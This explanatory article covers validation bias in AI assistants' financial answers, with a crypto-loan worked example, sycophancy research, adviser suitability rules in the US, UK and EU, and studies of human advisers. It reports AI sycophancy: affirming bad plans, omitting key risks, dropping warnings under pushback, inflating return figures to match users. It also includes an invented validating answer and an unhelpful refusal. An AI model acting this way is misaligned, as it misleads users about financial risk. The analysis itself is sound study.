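# Validation bias in AI answers to personal financial decisions

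## What is validation bias in answers about money, and when is agreement a fault?

Validation bias is an AI assistant's tendency to affirm the choice a user favoured before asking (the user's leaning) when the facts give reason to challenge it. An assistant here is a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Validation bias is sycophancy applied to decisions, where sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

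Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five operational definitions in the literature. They also point out that in ordinary use the word implies a flatterer with something to gain. Applied to a model, it describes a pattern in the answers without implying a motive.

Estimates of how many people ask AI assistants about money vary widely, mostly because the surveys ask different groups different questions. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup study in which three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those who sought it, or roughly 14% of all adults, had used AI tools. Morga's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) covers the same survey, but its headline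 figure fits only the people who sought guidance. Other American estimates range from 7% in 2025 (up from 3% a year earlier) in Walster and Waters's *The Early Adopters* to nearly one in four in PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice* (2026).

The research company JD Power reports much heavier use. In its *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026), 53% of bank customers had turned to AI for financial advice in the previous three months. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a JD Power survey of 4,000 people that put the share at 40%. Yet when JD Power asked consumers about their sources of financial information, only 14% said they use AI tools or chatbots. The 53% is also hard to reconcile with a Pew survey of February 2026, covered in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*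 (2026), in which 49% of American adults used chatbots for any purpose. Some of JD Power's respondents may have counted AI features inside banking apps or search engines. The most defensible estimate seems to be that between one in seven and one in four American adults use AI for financial advice over a year.

TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025) reports a Lloyds Banking Group finding that 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year for budgeting, saving or finding information about money. Much of that use involves no decision. Credit Connect's *Over 28m use AI to manage their money* (2025) reports that 37% of users had sought investment research and recommendations, 39% help with future planning such as pensions, and 26% strategies for managing debt. On those numbers, about a fifth of British adults have consulted AI about investments.

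### A loan to buy cryptocurrency

Suppose a user wants to take out a $50,000 personal loan, put all of it into cryptocurrency, and asks an assistant only where to find good rates. The leaning is plain, and the question takes it for granted. Assume the best offer is 12% a year over five years, or 1% a month for 60 months. The standard loan formula gives the monthly payment:

50,000 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1.01⁻⁶⁰) ≈ $1,112

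Over five years the user pays back about $66,700, of which about $16,700 is interest.

The return needed to break even depends on where the monthly payments come from. If they come out of salary, the coins must be worth $66,700 at the end, a rise of about a third, or 5.9% a year. That is a minimum, because it assumes the salary money would otherwise have earned nothing. If the user has to sell coins to make the payments, the holding must grow by 1% a month, which compounds to 12.7% a year. The growth must also be fairly steady, since an early fall forces the user to sell more coins at low prices. Tax and trading fees raise both figures.

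If the price halves within the first year, the user has paid about $13,300 and still owes about $42,200, while the coins are worth $25,000. Selling everything leaves a debt of roughly $17,200, which takes another seventeen months to clear at the same monthly payment. If the user holds on and the price never recovers, they will have paid $66,700 for coins worth $25,000, a loss of $41,700.

This doesn't make the plan wrong for everybody. A person with two million dollars in savings could lose everything they put into the plan and live much as before, though they would have little reason to borrow at 12%. But an assistant is at fault if it agrees to the plan when the user has only a few thousand dollars in the bank.

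Whether agreement counts as validation bias therefore depends on the facts. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim or preference, or lets it pass, when it needs correction or qualification. The study's automated grader first assigns the user's claim one of seven validity labels, such as valid, contested or unsupported. It then classifies the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader flags a response only when the claim warranted correction and the model failed to challenge it. Strongly challenging a valid claim is a separate error, inappropriate pushback. By this standard, an assistant is right to agree with a user who wants to clear a 24% credit card debt before buying any coins, and a study that counted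 every "yes" as sycophancy would score that answer wrongly. The approach requires somebody to decide in advance which plans are bad, which is often the hard part when the decision is about money.

Three invented answers to the loan question show the difference in practice. A validating answer might read:

> It's a good idea to shop around first! For $50,000 over five years, you could compare online lenders with your local credit union and get prequalified with several of them. At 12%, you would pay about $1,112 a month. Would you like help choosing which coins to start with?

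A refusal might read:

> I can't help with borrowing money to invest in cryptocurrency. Please speak to a licensed financial adviser.

A sound answer would be longer:

> At 12% over five years, this loan costs about $1,112 a month and $16,700 in interest. If the price halves in the first year, you would hold $25,000 in coins and owe about $42,000. Before you compare lenders, it would help to work out whether you could keep up the payments from your salary if the coins became worthless, and still have savings for an emergency. If not, I would advise against this loan. Buying a small amount each month out of income gives you a stake without the debt. If you do go ahead, I suggest comparing annual percentage rates with fees included and checking that you can repay early without a penalty.

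The refusal doesn't endorse the plan, but it tells the user nothing new, and the user can still apply to a lender. In the sound answer, the assistant addresses the plan and then answers the question about rates. It also asks for the two facts the advice depends on, much as the suitability rules for human advisers require a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances, aims and capacity for loss.

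### The forms validation takes

Open endorsement is the easiest form to recognise, as when an assistant tells the borrower that bold investors have always used other people's money. It may not be the most common form, though. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, models in one large study rarely wrote that a user was "right" and tended to express approval in neutral, academic-sounding language. A financial example would be "your approach, while aggressive, reflects a considered view of the asset's long-term potential".

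Leaving out the main risk is harder to spot. Every figure in the validating answer above is correct, and the answer doesn't explicitly praise the plan to buy cryptocurrency. It fails because it doesn't mention that the coins could lose value while the debt remains. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in personal advice. In its account, when a user states a view and asks what to do next, a model that offers suggestions without questioning the view has implicitly affirmed it. A user who asks only about rates invites this kind of answer.

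An assistant can also give a good answer and then abandon it when the user pushes back. Suppose the assistant warns about the loan, the user says the assistant is being far too timid, and the assistant withdraws the warning. The user's objection doesn't change the arithmetic. If the user had instead said they had $400,000 in savings, revising the answer would have been correct.

It can be hard to tell whether a model changed its answer because of new facts or because the user pushed back. Michigan Public describes a financial planner, Danielle Harrison, who asked a model how to structure a firm that Harrison's husband was joining. The model confidently recommended an S corporation, a type of company with some tax advantages. Harrison kept prodding and supplying more information, and by the end it recommended an LLC. Whether that change was justified depends on what the extra information was.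 *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested models on finance tasks with known answers and found low-to-modest drops in performance when a user contradicted a correct answer. Those tasks involved retrieving evidence from documents, which differs from responding to a person who is defending a plan they are attached to.

The last form is accepting a false premise. For example, the user might write, "Since bitcoin always recovers within two years, what's the best two-year loan?" An assistant that calculates the payment, about $2,354 a month at 12%, has accepted a claim about the market that no one can guarantee. This error affects the rest of the answer, because the user's only reason for choosing a short loan with payments more than twice as high is the belief in a quick recovery.

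Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy make a distinction that cuts across these forms. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* explains that numerical sycophancy occurs when a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, while verbal sycophancy lies in the flattery, reassurance and tone. Suppose an assistant would normally suggest 8% a year as a planning assumption for the coins, but raises it to 20% once the user mentions expecting 30%. This is numerical sycophancy even if the answer contains no flattery. The change matters because a borrower who sells coins to meet the payments needs a 12.7% return to break even, so the higher assumption makes a losing plan look profitable.

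Verbal sycophancy is easier to notice and perhaps easier to forgive. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio whom Michigan Public interviewed, finds it calming when ChatGPT confirms that his financial plans look OK, and tells it to "quit that" when it starts calling all his ideas great. The MIT team doubts that sycophancy is always harmful, arguing that some people respond better to kind, supportive advice. Its experiments on this are still under way. The point seems fair about tone, since the sound answer above could be warmer and still be sound, but it is much harder to see how a wrong number would benefit a borrower.

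### What makes an answer about money good

People who study financial answers use at least three standards to judge whether a plan needed correcting. The first is factual correctness, or whether the statements are true. The second is agreement with economic theory, or whether the advice matches what an economist's model would recommend. The theory is usually life-cycle theory, which describes how a household should save, invest and spend over a lifetime. The third is fit to the person, or whether the advice suits this user's income, debts, family and tolerance for loss.

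The validating answer about the loan is factually correct, because the payment is $1,112. It fails on theory because it omits that borrowing at 12% to hold a volatile asset makes sense only if the expected return exceeds 12% by enough to reward the risk. Its fit cannot be judged without knowing what the user earns and owns. Two researchers using different standards could therefore grade the same answer in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

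Fit is the hardest standard to meet because an assistant knows only what the user tells it. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain describes Suzy, a hypothetical 63-year-old retiree who asks a chatbot when to claim Social Security and how to handle her retirement savings. She gets a clear, well-reasoned plan, but it may ignore a younger spouse in poor health, which can reverse the advice on when to claim. It may also overlook a rise in Medicare premiums two years later.

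Suzy may never find out, which is why economists class financial advice as a credence good, meaning that buyers often cannot judge its quality even after buying it, as with a mechanic's diagnosis. Jain notes that a bad tax move may not surface until an audit, and a bad plan for drawing down a pension may not hurt until the stock market falls. Even with the crypto loan, where the user can check the price every morning, the price is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. If the coins triple, the borrower will remember the validating answer as excellent, although the gain does not change how risky the loan was when it was taken out. Users' satisfaction with financial answers is therefore weak evidence that the answers were good.

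### Evidence from personal advice

The largest study of how readily assistants affirm people's decisions comes from outside finance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of prompts and measured how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. They report that, across the models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

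On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The Decoder reads the paper's chart as placing the models between 38 and 55 percentage points above that. On average, the models endorsed close to 87% of the actions, more than double the human share. The human answers came from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies, so they may be blunter than a friend's advice.

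One of the other two sets held 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The second held 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, including deception and forgery, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would blame them, and read either an affirming or a critical reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either an affirming or a critical model over eight rounds. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger. Participants also rated the affirming replies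 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence on their judgement.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the loan example, a borrower may well take a plain list of lenders as approval of the decision to borrow.

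How far the results apply to financial decisions is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues used advice requests on personal and social topics and ran experiments about quarrels, but they did not test financial plans. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, the Llama 3 family and Mistral-7B, were already old when the paper appeared in March 2026. Unlike a quarrel, a financial plan can also have flaws that arithmetic reveals. Perhaps that makes a model more likely to object, but a user who asks only for good rates has given it no particular reason to do the calculations.

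## What must a regulated adviser do when a client's plan is a bad one?

A regulated adviser who endorses a client's plan is as responsible for that advice as if the plan had been the adviser's own idea. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union legally require recommendations to suit the client, a standard usually called suitability, and none of them accepts the client's enthusiasm as a sufficient basis for a recommendation. The client can usually go ahead with an unsuitable plan anyway, and the adviser can often help. The adviser's duties also depend heavily on whether the adviser made a recommendation. How well advisers meet these duties, and whether the duties bind the companies behind AI assistants, are separate questions.

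### Investment advisers in the United States

American law distinguishes investment advisers, who sell advice, from brokers, who carry out trades and may recommend some of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but the Act doesn't define that duty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides it into a duty of care, which requires advice that is suitable and in the client's best interest, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids advisers to put their own interests ahead of the client's.

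Under the interpretation, an adviser must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", but this isn't permission to agree with whatever plan the client proposes for reaching them. If a client wants a comfortable retirement and proposes to get there with penny stocks, the adviser has to judge the penny stocks against that goal. That involves asking whether the client is willing to bear the risk, whether they can afford to, and whether the possible gain justifies it. The client's preference for penny stocks answers only the first question.

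In an SEC example close to the cryptocurrency loan, buying a particular security with borrowed money may be against the interest of a client with conservative aims, even if buying it outright would be fine. Penny stocks call for heightened scrutiny. The adviser must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, so a client's assurance that bitcoin always recovers within two years would not be enough to support a recommendation.

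The duty of loyalty covers any interest that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. The SEC's enforcement examples are fairly crude, such as advisers who kept the profitable trades for their own accounts, but the wording seems broad enough to include an adviser who goes along with a bad plan for fear of losing the client's fees. An adviser can deal with a conflict by disclosing it and getting the client's informed consent, but the SEC adds that disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. Even a sophisticated client cannot waive the fiduciary duty in general terms. The adviser and client can, however, agree to limit the scope of the job. For example, an adviser who sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably has no duty to monitor what happens next.

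An adviser can violate one of the Act's two main antifraud provisions through negligence, without intending harm, so carelessly approving a client's idea can be a violation.

### Brokers and the meaning of a recommendation

Brokers have had to follow Regulation Best Interest since June 2020. The rule (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*) requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". The broker must disclose material facts, take care in making the recommendation, manage conflicts of interest and keep written compliance policies.

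The care obligation grew out of an older rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* has three parts:

- **Reasonable-basis suitability** means the product must suit at least some investors, and the broker must understand it. Recommending something without understanding its risks and rewards is a violation in itself.
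- **Customer-specific suitability** means it must also suit this customer. A fund that holds only semiconductor shares could pass the first test and fail here if the customer needs the money next year.
- **Quantitative suitability** applies to a series of trades. Each may be defensible alone, while together they are excessive because the costs eat up the account.

Regulation Best Interest keeps all three tests, replaces "suitable" with "in the best interest", and requires the broker to consider cost. Rule 2111 no longer applies where the newer regulation does, so it now mainly covers customers such as companies and charities, rather than individuals investing for personal or household purposes. Rule 2111 also forbids a broker to recommend an investment without a reasonable basis for believing that the customer can afford the commitment.

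How much stricter the new standard is is debatable. Some commenters on the draft called it "suitability-plus" and asked for a "true best interest standard" instead. Others wanted brokers to meet a fiduciary standard at least as strict as the one for investment advisers. The SEC kept separate standards for brokers and advisers when it adopted the rule, although its *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations traces both to the same fiduciary principles. A broker does not have to find the single best product, but the recommendation must have been reasonable given the facts at the time.

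These duties apply only if there is a recommendation. Under the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), a communication is more likely to count as one if it could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action", and the more closely it is tailored to the customer. Telling someone the annual contribution limit for a retirement account is education. Giving an acquaintance a business card at a dinner party and offering to talk about investing is not a recommendation either.

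Suppose a customer tells a salesperson over the phone that they want to put everything into one semiconductor fund. The reply "With your time horizon, you should do it today" is plainly a recommendation. "I can place that order for you" does not seem to be one. "A lot of my clients have done well with that one" is harder to classify, and it is perhaps the most natural way for a salesperson to agree.

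A broker who advises against a fund may still buy it for the customer. The Insured Retirement Institute's *Overview of Reg BI* (2022), an industry summary, notes that the regulation doesn't require brokers to refuse an order that goes against their recommendation, and that it doesn't cover trades the customer initiates, even if the same broker gave the customer a separate recommendation.

### What the adviser has to find out first

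Before recommending anything, a broker needs the customer's investment profile. The eCFR text lists the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk, plus anything else the customer discloses. Under FINRA's rule, brokers are expected to look into every item on its matching list unless they can document why one is irrelevant.

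Investment advisers have more discretion over what to ask, but the SEC expects them to ask at least about a retail client's finances, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. A full financial plan also calls for details of the client's income, debts, marital status, taxes and insurance. An adviser with an ongoing client relationship may need to ask again when the client retires or divorces. Advisers can generally rely on the client's answers, and the SEC would not blame an adviser who was misled by a client.

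European rules require the firm to learn about the client's knowledge and experience, their financial situation (including their ability to bear losses), and their objectives (including their tolerance for risk). Ability to bear losses and tolerance for risk are easy to confuse. Somebody who wants to borrow $50,000 for cryptocurrency has shown a high tolerance for risk, but the adviser still doesn't know whether they could pay their rent if the price halved.

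None of the lists has a separate entry for the plan the client already favours. That plan might count as evidence of their objectives or as other information they have disclosed, but it doesn't replace the rest of the profile.

### American retirement advice after March 2026

Stricter duties can apply to money in a workplace pension. As Mercer's *DOL revives narrower definition of fiduciary investment advice* (2026) explains, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) requires fiduciaries to act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan and its members. They can be personally liable if they don't.

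The long-running dispute is over who counts as a fiduciary. Under a Labor Department regulation from 1975, a paid adviser who doesn't control the money becomes one only by meeting a five-part test. The adviser must regularly make recommendations about investments or their value, and must have a mutual understanding with the client that the advice will serve as a primary basis for investment decisions and be tailored to the plan's needs.

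People often move a workplace pension into an individual retirement account (IRA) only once in their lives, so advice about such a rollover tends to fail the requirement of regularity. The Department of Labor tried to bring this advice within ERISA with a new rule in 2024, but two Texas courts suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down on March 12 and 17, 2026, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026). The Department of Labor (2026) restored the five-part test on March 18 and announced that it had no current plans for another rule. That was still the position in July, according to Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026).

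The Department of Labor has also revived its *Advisory Opinion 2005-23A* (2005). Under the opinion, a recommendation to withdraw money from a plan is not advice about a particular investment, and the money no longer belongs to the plan once it is withdrawn. An outside adviser therefore does not become an ERISA fiduciary by recommending a rollover into an account that pays the adviser fees. Someone who is already a fiduciary of the plan must still act prudently and solely in the member's interest.

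In Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026), opponents of the 2024 rule argue that the SEC's standard and state regulation protect savers well enough. Tim Hauser, a former senior official at the department, objects that insurance agents can present themselves as investment professionals without taking on ERISA's obligations. The opponents have a fair point about securities, since Regulation Best Interest expressly covers recommendations to roll over a pension. Hauser's objection is stronger for fixed annuities, which are insurance products and generally fall outside the SEC's rules.

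### Suitability, appropriateness and execution-only dealing in Europe

European law distinguishes more sharply between advising and dealing. Under MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment services, a firm that gives personal investment advice must assess its suitability for the client. The UK kept this structure after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, sets out the British version in its Conduct of Business Sourcebook.

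A suitable recommendation has to meet the client's objectives and carry only risks that the client can afford and understand. If the firm can't get the information it needs to judge this, it must not make a recommendation. An EU firm also must not recommend anything if nothing it offers is suitable.

A client who buys without advice gets less protection. For complex products, the firm must carry out an appropriateness test, but this checks only whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, so a retired derivatives trader with no savings could pass easily. If the client fails, the firm must warn them, but it can use a standardised warning. In most cases it may then go ahead if the client still wants to.

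A firm can skip even this test for simpler products, such as listed shares and ordinary retail funds, if the client initiated the deal and the firm has told them that it isn't checking whether the product is right for them. This exemption for execution-only dealing doesn't apply if the firm gives the client a new loan to pay for the investment.

### The insistent client

In British guidance, the FCA calls a client "insistent" only when a firm has made a personal recommendation and the client wants the firm to arrange a different transaction. A firm can't avoid giving advice by declaring at the outset that the client is insistent.

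If the firm decides to proceed, it should tell the client clearly that it has not recommended the transaction, explain why, and describe the risks. It should also obtain and keep the client's acknowledgement, in their own words where possible, that the transaction goes against the firm's advice and is at the client's request. A sentence such as "I know I am giving up £12,000 a year for life" is better evidence of understanding than a signature under a paragraph the firm wrote.

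The firm can decline the business. If it goes ahead, its advice stays the same. An adviser who changes the recommendation to match what the client wants has given unsuitable advice, even if the client insisted. The sound answer about the cryptocurrency loan in the previous section similarly gave a warning and reasons before helping with the loan.

The procedure is open to abuse. An adviser who earns more if the transaction goes through could write a negative report and then hint that the client need only sign a form. The provisions on insistent clients are only guidance, although the duty to give suitable advice beforehand is binding. Regulation Best Interest has no equivalent procedure. A broker may carry out an order that goes against the recommendation, but the regulation doesn't provide for a final warning or the client's own explanation.

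### Moving a secure pension at 58

A hypothetical 58-year-old client has 15,000 in savings, in pounds or dollars. A former employer's pension scheme will pay them 12,000 a year, rising with prices, from age 65 for life. The scheme offers 200,000 if the client gives up this pension, and the client wants to put all of it into one technology fund.

The fund would have to earn about 2.1% a year above inflation, after charges, to pay the same income until age 90, and about 2.8% to last until 95. A share fund could well manage that, so the plan isn't absurd. But if the fund fell by 30% in the first year and earned 2.1% above inflation from then on, the money would run out soon after the client turned 80, while the pension would have kept paying. The client has only 15,000 in savings to fall back on. The answer might differ for someone in very poor health or with another secure pension.

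The client's treatment depends on where they take the plan:

| Who the client approaches | When they may recommend it | If the client wants to go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| US investment adviser | With a reasonable belief that it is in the client's best interest | Depends on the agreed service |
| US broker | On much the same test, applied when making the recommendation | May place the order |
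| UK pension transfer adviser | With clear evidence that it is in the client's best interests | May arrange it after warnings and an acknowledgement, or decline |
| UK or EU dealing platform, once the money has left the pension | Makes no recommendation | May sell an ordinary fund without checking whether the client can afford a loss |

The British rules are by far the most demanding. Under FCA guidance, an adviser should start by assuming that giving up a secure pension is unsuitable. A specialist must give or check the advice, and the fee must normally be the same whether or not the transfer goes ahead, which removes a financial reason to agree to it. The FCA also allows a cheaper, abridged form of advice, in which the adviser can recommend keeping the pension or tell the client that the answer is unclear without full advice, but cannot recommend the transfer.

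If the benefits are worth more than £30,000, the scheme must also check that the member has taken advice from an authorised adviser before it releases the money. But the law doesn't require the member to follow that advice. Our 58-year-old could pay for advice, be told not to transfer, and transfer anyway, provided they find a pension provider willing to take the money.

In the United States, an investment adviser or broker who recommends the move must consider both the withdrawal and the fund. ERISA probably adds no further duty if the recommendation is a one-off from someone outside the retirement plan. The American rules described here don't require the client to consult an adviser first. If the scheme offers a lump sum, the client could move it to an IRA and buy the fund in a self-directed account without anyone assessing the decision.

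### When nobody volunteers a warning

Regulators leave that path open because people are entitled to take risks with their own money, and because cheap dealing would disappear if every order required a full financial review. Even so, the rules are much stricter about bad recommendations than about staying silent when a client's plan is bad.

A broker generally has no duty to monitor an account after a trade unless it has agreed to. If it has agreed, the SEC can treat its silence as an implicit recommendation to hold. FINRA's suitability rule also excludes general information about topics like diversification and compound returns, as long as it doesn't recommend a particular security. A firm can explain diversification on its website and then accept an order that puts a customer's whole pension into one fund.

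The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, goes further by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. It can apply even when a firm gives no advice. A platform that knows its customers regularly misunderstand a product can't keep selling it in the same way. But the duty doesn't oblige firms to give personal advice or to protect customers from risks they understood and accepted. It also doesn't settle how much a platform should say to a customer who is about to make an unwise but simple purchase.

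British firms have also been reluctant to speak up for fear of accidentally giving regulated advice. The targeted support regime, which opened in April 2026, is meant to ease that fear. Authorised firms can now offer a suggestion designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as pensioners who are withdrawing money too fast for it to last. The firm doesn't need to carry out a full individual assessment, but it must make clear that the suggestion is not personal advice. This makes it easier to volunteer a warning, but it doesn't replace the individual advice that our 58-year-old needs before giving up a secure pension.

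Some bad plans fall outside these rules. Regulation Best Interest covers securities and strategies involving them, and American regulators have not generally treated bitcoin as a security. A person who answered the $50,000 loan question with a list of lenders and an accurate monthly payment would probably not have made a recommendation under that regulation, and would not breach it by failing to mention that the coins could halve in value while the debt remained.

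## Do human advisers challenge their clients' mistakes?

Human advisers often don't challenge their clients' mistakes, and they sometimes encourage mistakes that earn them money. In an audit study, *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients, gave them different portfolios, and sent them to meet real financial advisers.

One portfolio chased returns by favouring investments that had recently done well. An adviser has a financial interest in encouraging that habit because it leads to more trading and more expensive funds. Other portfolios gave the adviser a reason to object. One contained company stock, and another held index funds, which track a whole market for very low fees. By the usual standards of finance, the client with the index funds had little to correct.

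The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees for a manager to pick the investments, even to clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced those that served the advisers' interests.

These advisers argued against a sound portfolio of index funds and supported a poor one, which suggests that they were motivated by fees. This differs somewhat from validation bias, because an adviser who merely wanted to agree would have praised the index funds too. The advice on company stock is less informative. A client who sells the stock has money to put into funds, so an adviser who recommends selling may be honest, self-interested or both.

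### Honest error

Many advisers may believe their own bad advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined how Canadian advisers invested their own money. An adviser who recommends expensive funds only for the commission would probably keep their own savings in cheaper ones.

Human advisers mostly didn't challenge their clients' mistakes. The 2018 draft of the paper covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers held 1.2% of their own money in passive funds, compared with 1.5% for their clients. The advisers' own funds charged slightly more (2.43% a year against 2.36%), and they chased returns slightly more than their clients did. After costs, both groups trailed comparable market benchmarks by about 3% a year. If the benchmark earned 6% a year, $100,000 would grow to about $321,000 in twenty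 years, but at 3% it would grow to about $181,000.

Advisers probably didn't buy bad funds just to persuade clients to do the same. More than 400 advisers left the business during the study, and those who kept portfolios at their old firms still chased returns and favoured expensive active funds, even though they no longer had clients to persuade. The advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds they bought only for themselves were worse, and they didn't need to buy those to persuade clients.

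Advisers also shaped their clients' choices. When an adviser died, retired or left, the clients moved to a new one. Before the move, about 1% of a client's purchases matched the new adviser's. Afterwards, that share more than quadrupled.

An adviser who thinks last year's winners will win again has no reason to challenge a client who thinks the same. A ban on commissions or a stricter legal duty wouldn't change their agreement, even though it looks like pandering from outside. Linnainmaa and colleagues don't rule out conflicts of interest elsewhere, and they note that a firm could profit from hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Some of the advisers in the audit may have been equally sincere when they argued against index funds.

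### Why agreement pays

Even an adviser who knows better can gain by going along with a client. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, model investors who are too nervous to take risks alone and hire a manager they trust, much as patients rely on a doctor. In the model, trust makes risk easier to bear. The investor puts a share *x* of their wealth into a risky fund:

x = (R − f) ÷ (a × v)

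Here *R* is the return the investor expects above the safe rate, *f* is the annual fee, *v* is the variance of the fund's returns, and *a* is the investor's anxiety about taking risk with this manager, which trust lowers. Switching to a less trusted manager would increase that anxiety, so the manager can charge a fee without losing every client to a cheaper rival. In the model's extreme case, where investors differ most in how attached they are to one manager, the fee is a quarter of the return the client expects.

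The fee depends on the return the client expects, whether or not that expectation is right. Suppose a client with $100,000 believes a technology fund will beat the safe rate by 8% a year, while the manager knows that 4% is realistic. Assume the client's anxiety is 3 and the variance of the fund's return is 0.04, which corresponds to annual volatility of 20%. The example also assumes that the manager could change the client's mind by talking to them, whereas in the paper managers influence clients only through fees and the funds they offer.

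| | Manager corrects the client | Manager goes along |
|---|---|---|
| Return the client expects above the safe rate | 4% | 8% |
| Annual fee | 1% | 2% |
| Amount invested | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Manager's yearly income | $250 | $1,000 |
| Yearly gain the client expects | $375 | $1,500 |
| Yearly gain on the realistic return | $375 | −$500 |

The last two rows subtract the fee and a money value for the discomfort of bearing risk. Doubling the client's expectation doubles both the fee rate and the amount invested, so the manager earns four times as much. The client expects to be $1,500 better off but is actually worse off than if the money had stayed in the bank.

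Under the same formula, the manager has a financial reason to correct a client who is too pessimistic but not one who is too optimistic, because a more hopeful client invests more and pays a higher fee.

A manager might still challenge clients to build a reputation for good results. Gennaioli and colleagues find that this incentive outweighs the incentive to pander when clients have no special attachment to one manager, because competition has already driven the profit from pandering to zero. When clients are completely loyal, the incentive to pander can be stronger if managers care mainly about present income or if returns are a poor guide to skill. The second condition seems realistic, given how much luck affects investment returns over a few years.

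### What clients get from trust

The corrected client in the example still gains $375 a year after paying the fee. Without a trusted manager, the investors in the model would leave all their money in the bank. Gennaioli and colleagues therefore consider advice valuable even when it is generic and expensive, though they acknowledge that pandering can reduce welfare.

*Trust and Delegated Investing*, by Weber, Germann and Loos, describes an experiment in which participants played a game that measured how trustworthy each manager was, then invested through those managers. They took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even one who charged more. *Trust Busting* reports that after a large shock to trust, real investors moved money from advisers to banks, but withdrew less from advisers who also offered financial planning. That study mainly concerns the fear of theft, though,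 and a client can trust an adviser not to steal while still being nervous about shares.

Advisers do correct some mistakes. Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases*, studied a large Swiss retail bank and found that its advisers reduced some of their clients' behavioural biases. But the advisers also made the clients' stock trading less profitable, and the reduction in biases didn't make up for the lower profits.

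### Clients who ignore good advice

Removing the adviser's conflict of interest doesn't ensure that clients benefit either. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) worked with one of Germany's largest brokerages to offer unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. About 5% accepted.

*Good Financial Advice*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the advice was free and that those who accepted it were more often male, older, wealthier, more experienced and more financially sophisticated. The investors who most needed help were the least likely to accept it. Those who accepted the advice hardly followed it, and their portfolios became only slightly more efficient, although the researchers judged that following it would have helped.

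The German customers may have disagreed with the advice, or they may never have got round to following it. Either way, an adviser's sound warning may change nothing. An adviser who is paid only when the client acts will also be tempted to recommend what the client already wanted to do.

The Canadian clients were much more responsive to their advisers. Trust may explain the difference, since the Canadians already had an adviser while the Germans received an unsolicited offer. If so, the advisers most able to change a client's mind are also the ones who, in the *Money Doctors* model, profit most from not doing so. The German result also means that researchers need to measure the quality of advice separately from its effect on behavior.

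### Advisers and models on the same cases

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared human advisers with AI. They asked 190 professional advisers to recommend one of seven portfolios, numbered from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest), for each of ten fictional clients. The clients were described by details such as age, wealth, income and investment experience. They then gave the same cases to ChatGPT and Gemini, both with and without details of the human advisers' own characteristics and portfolios.

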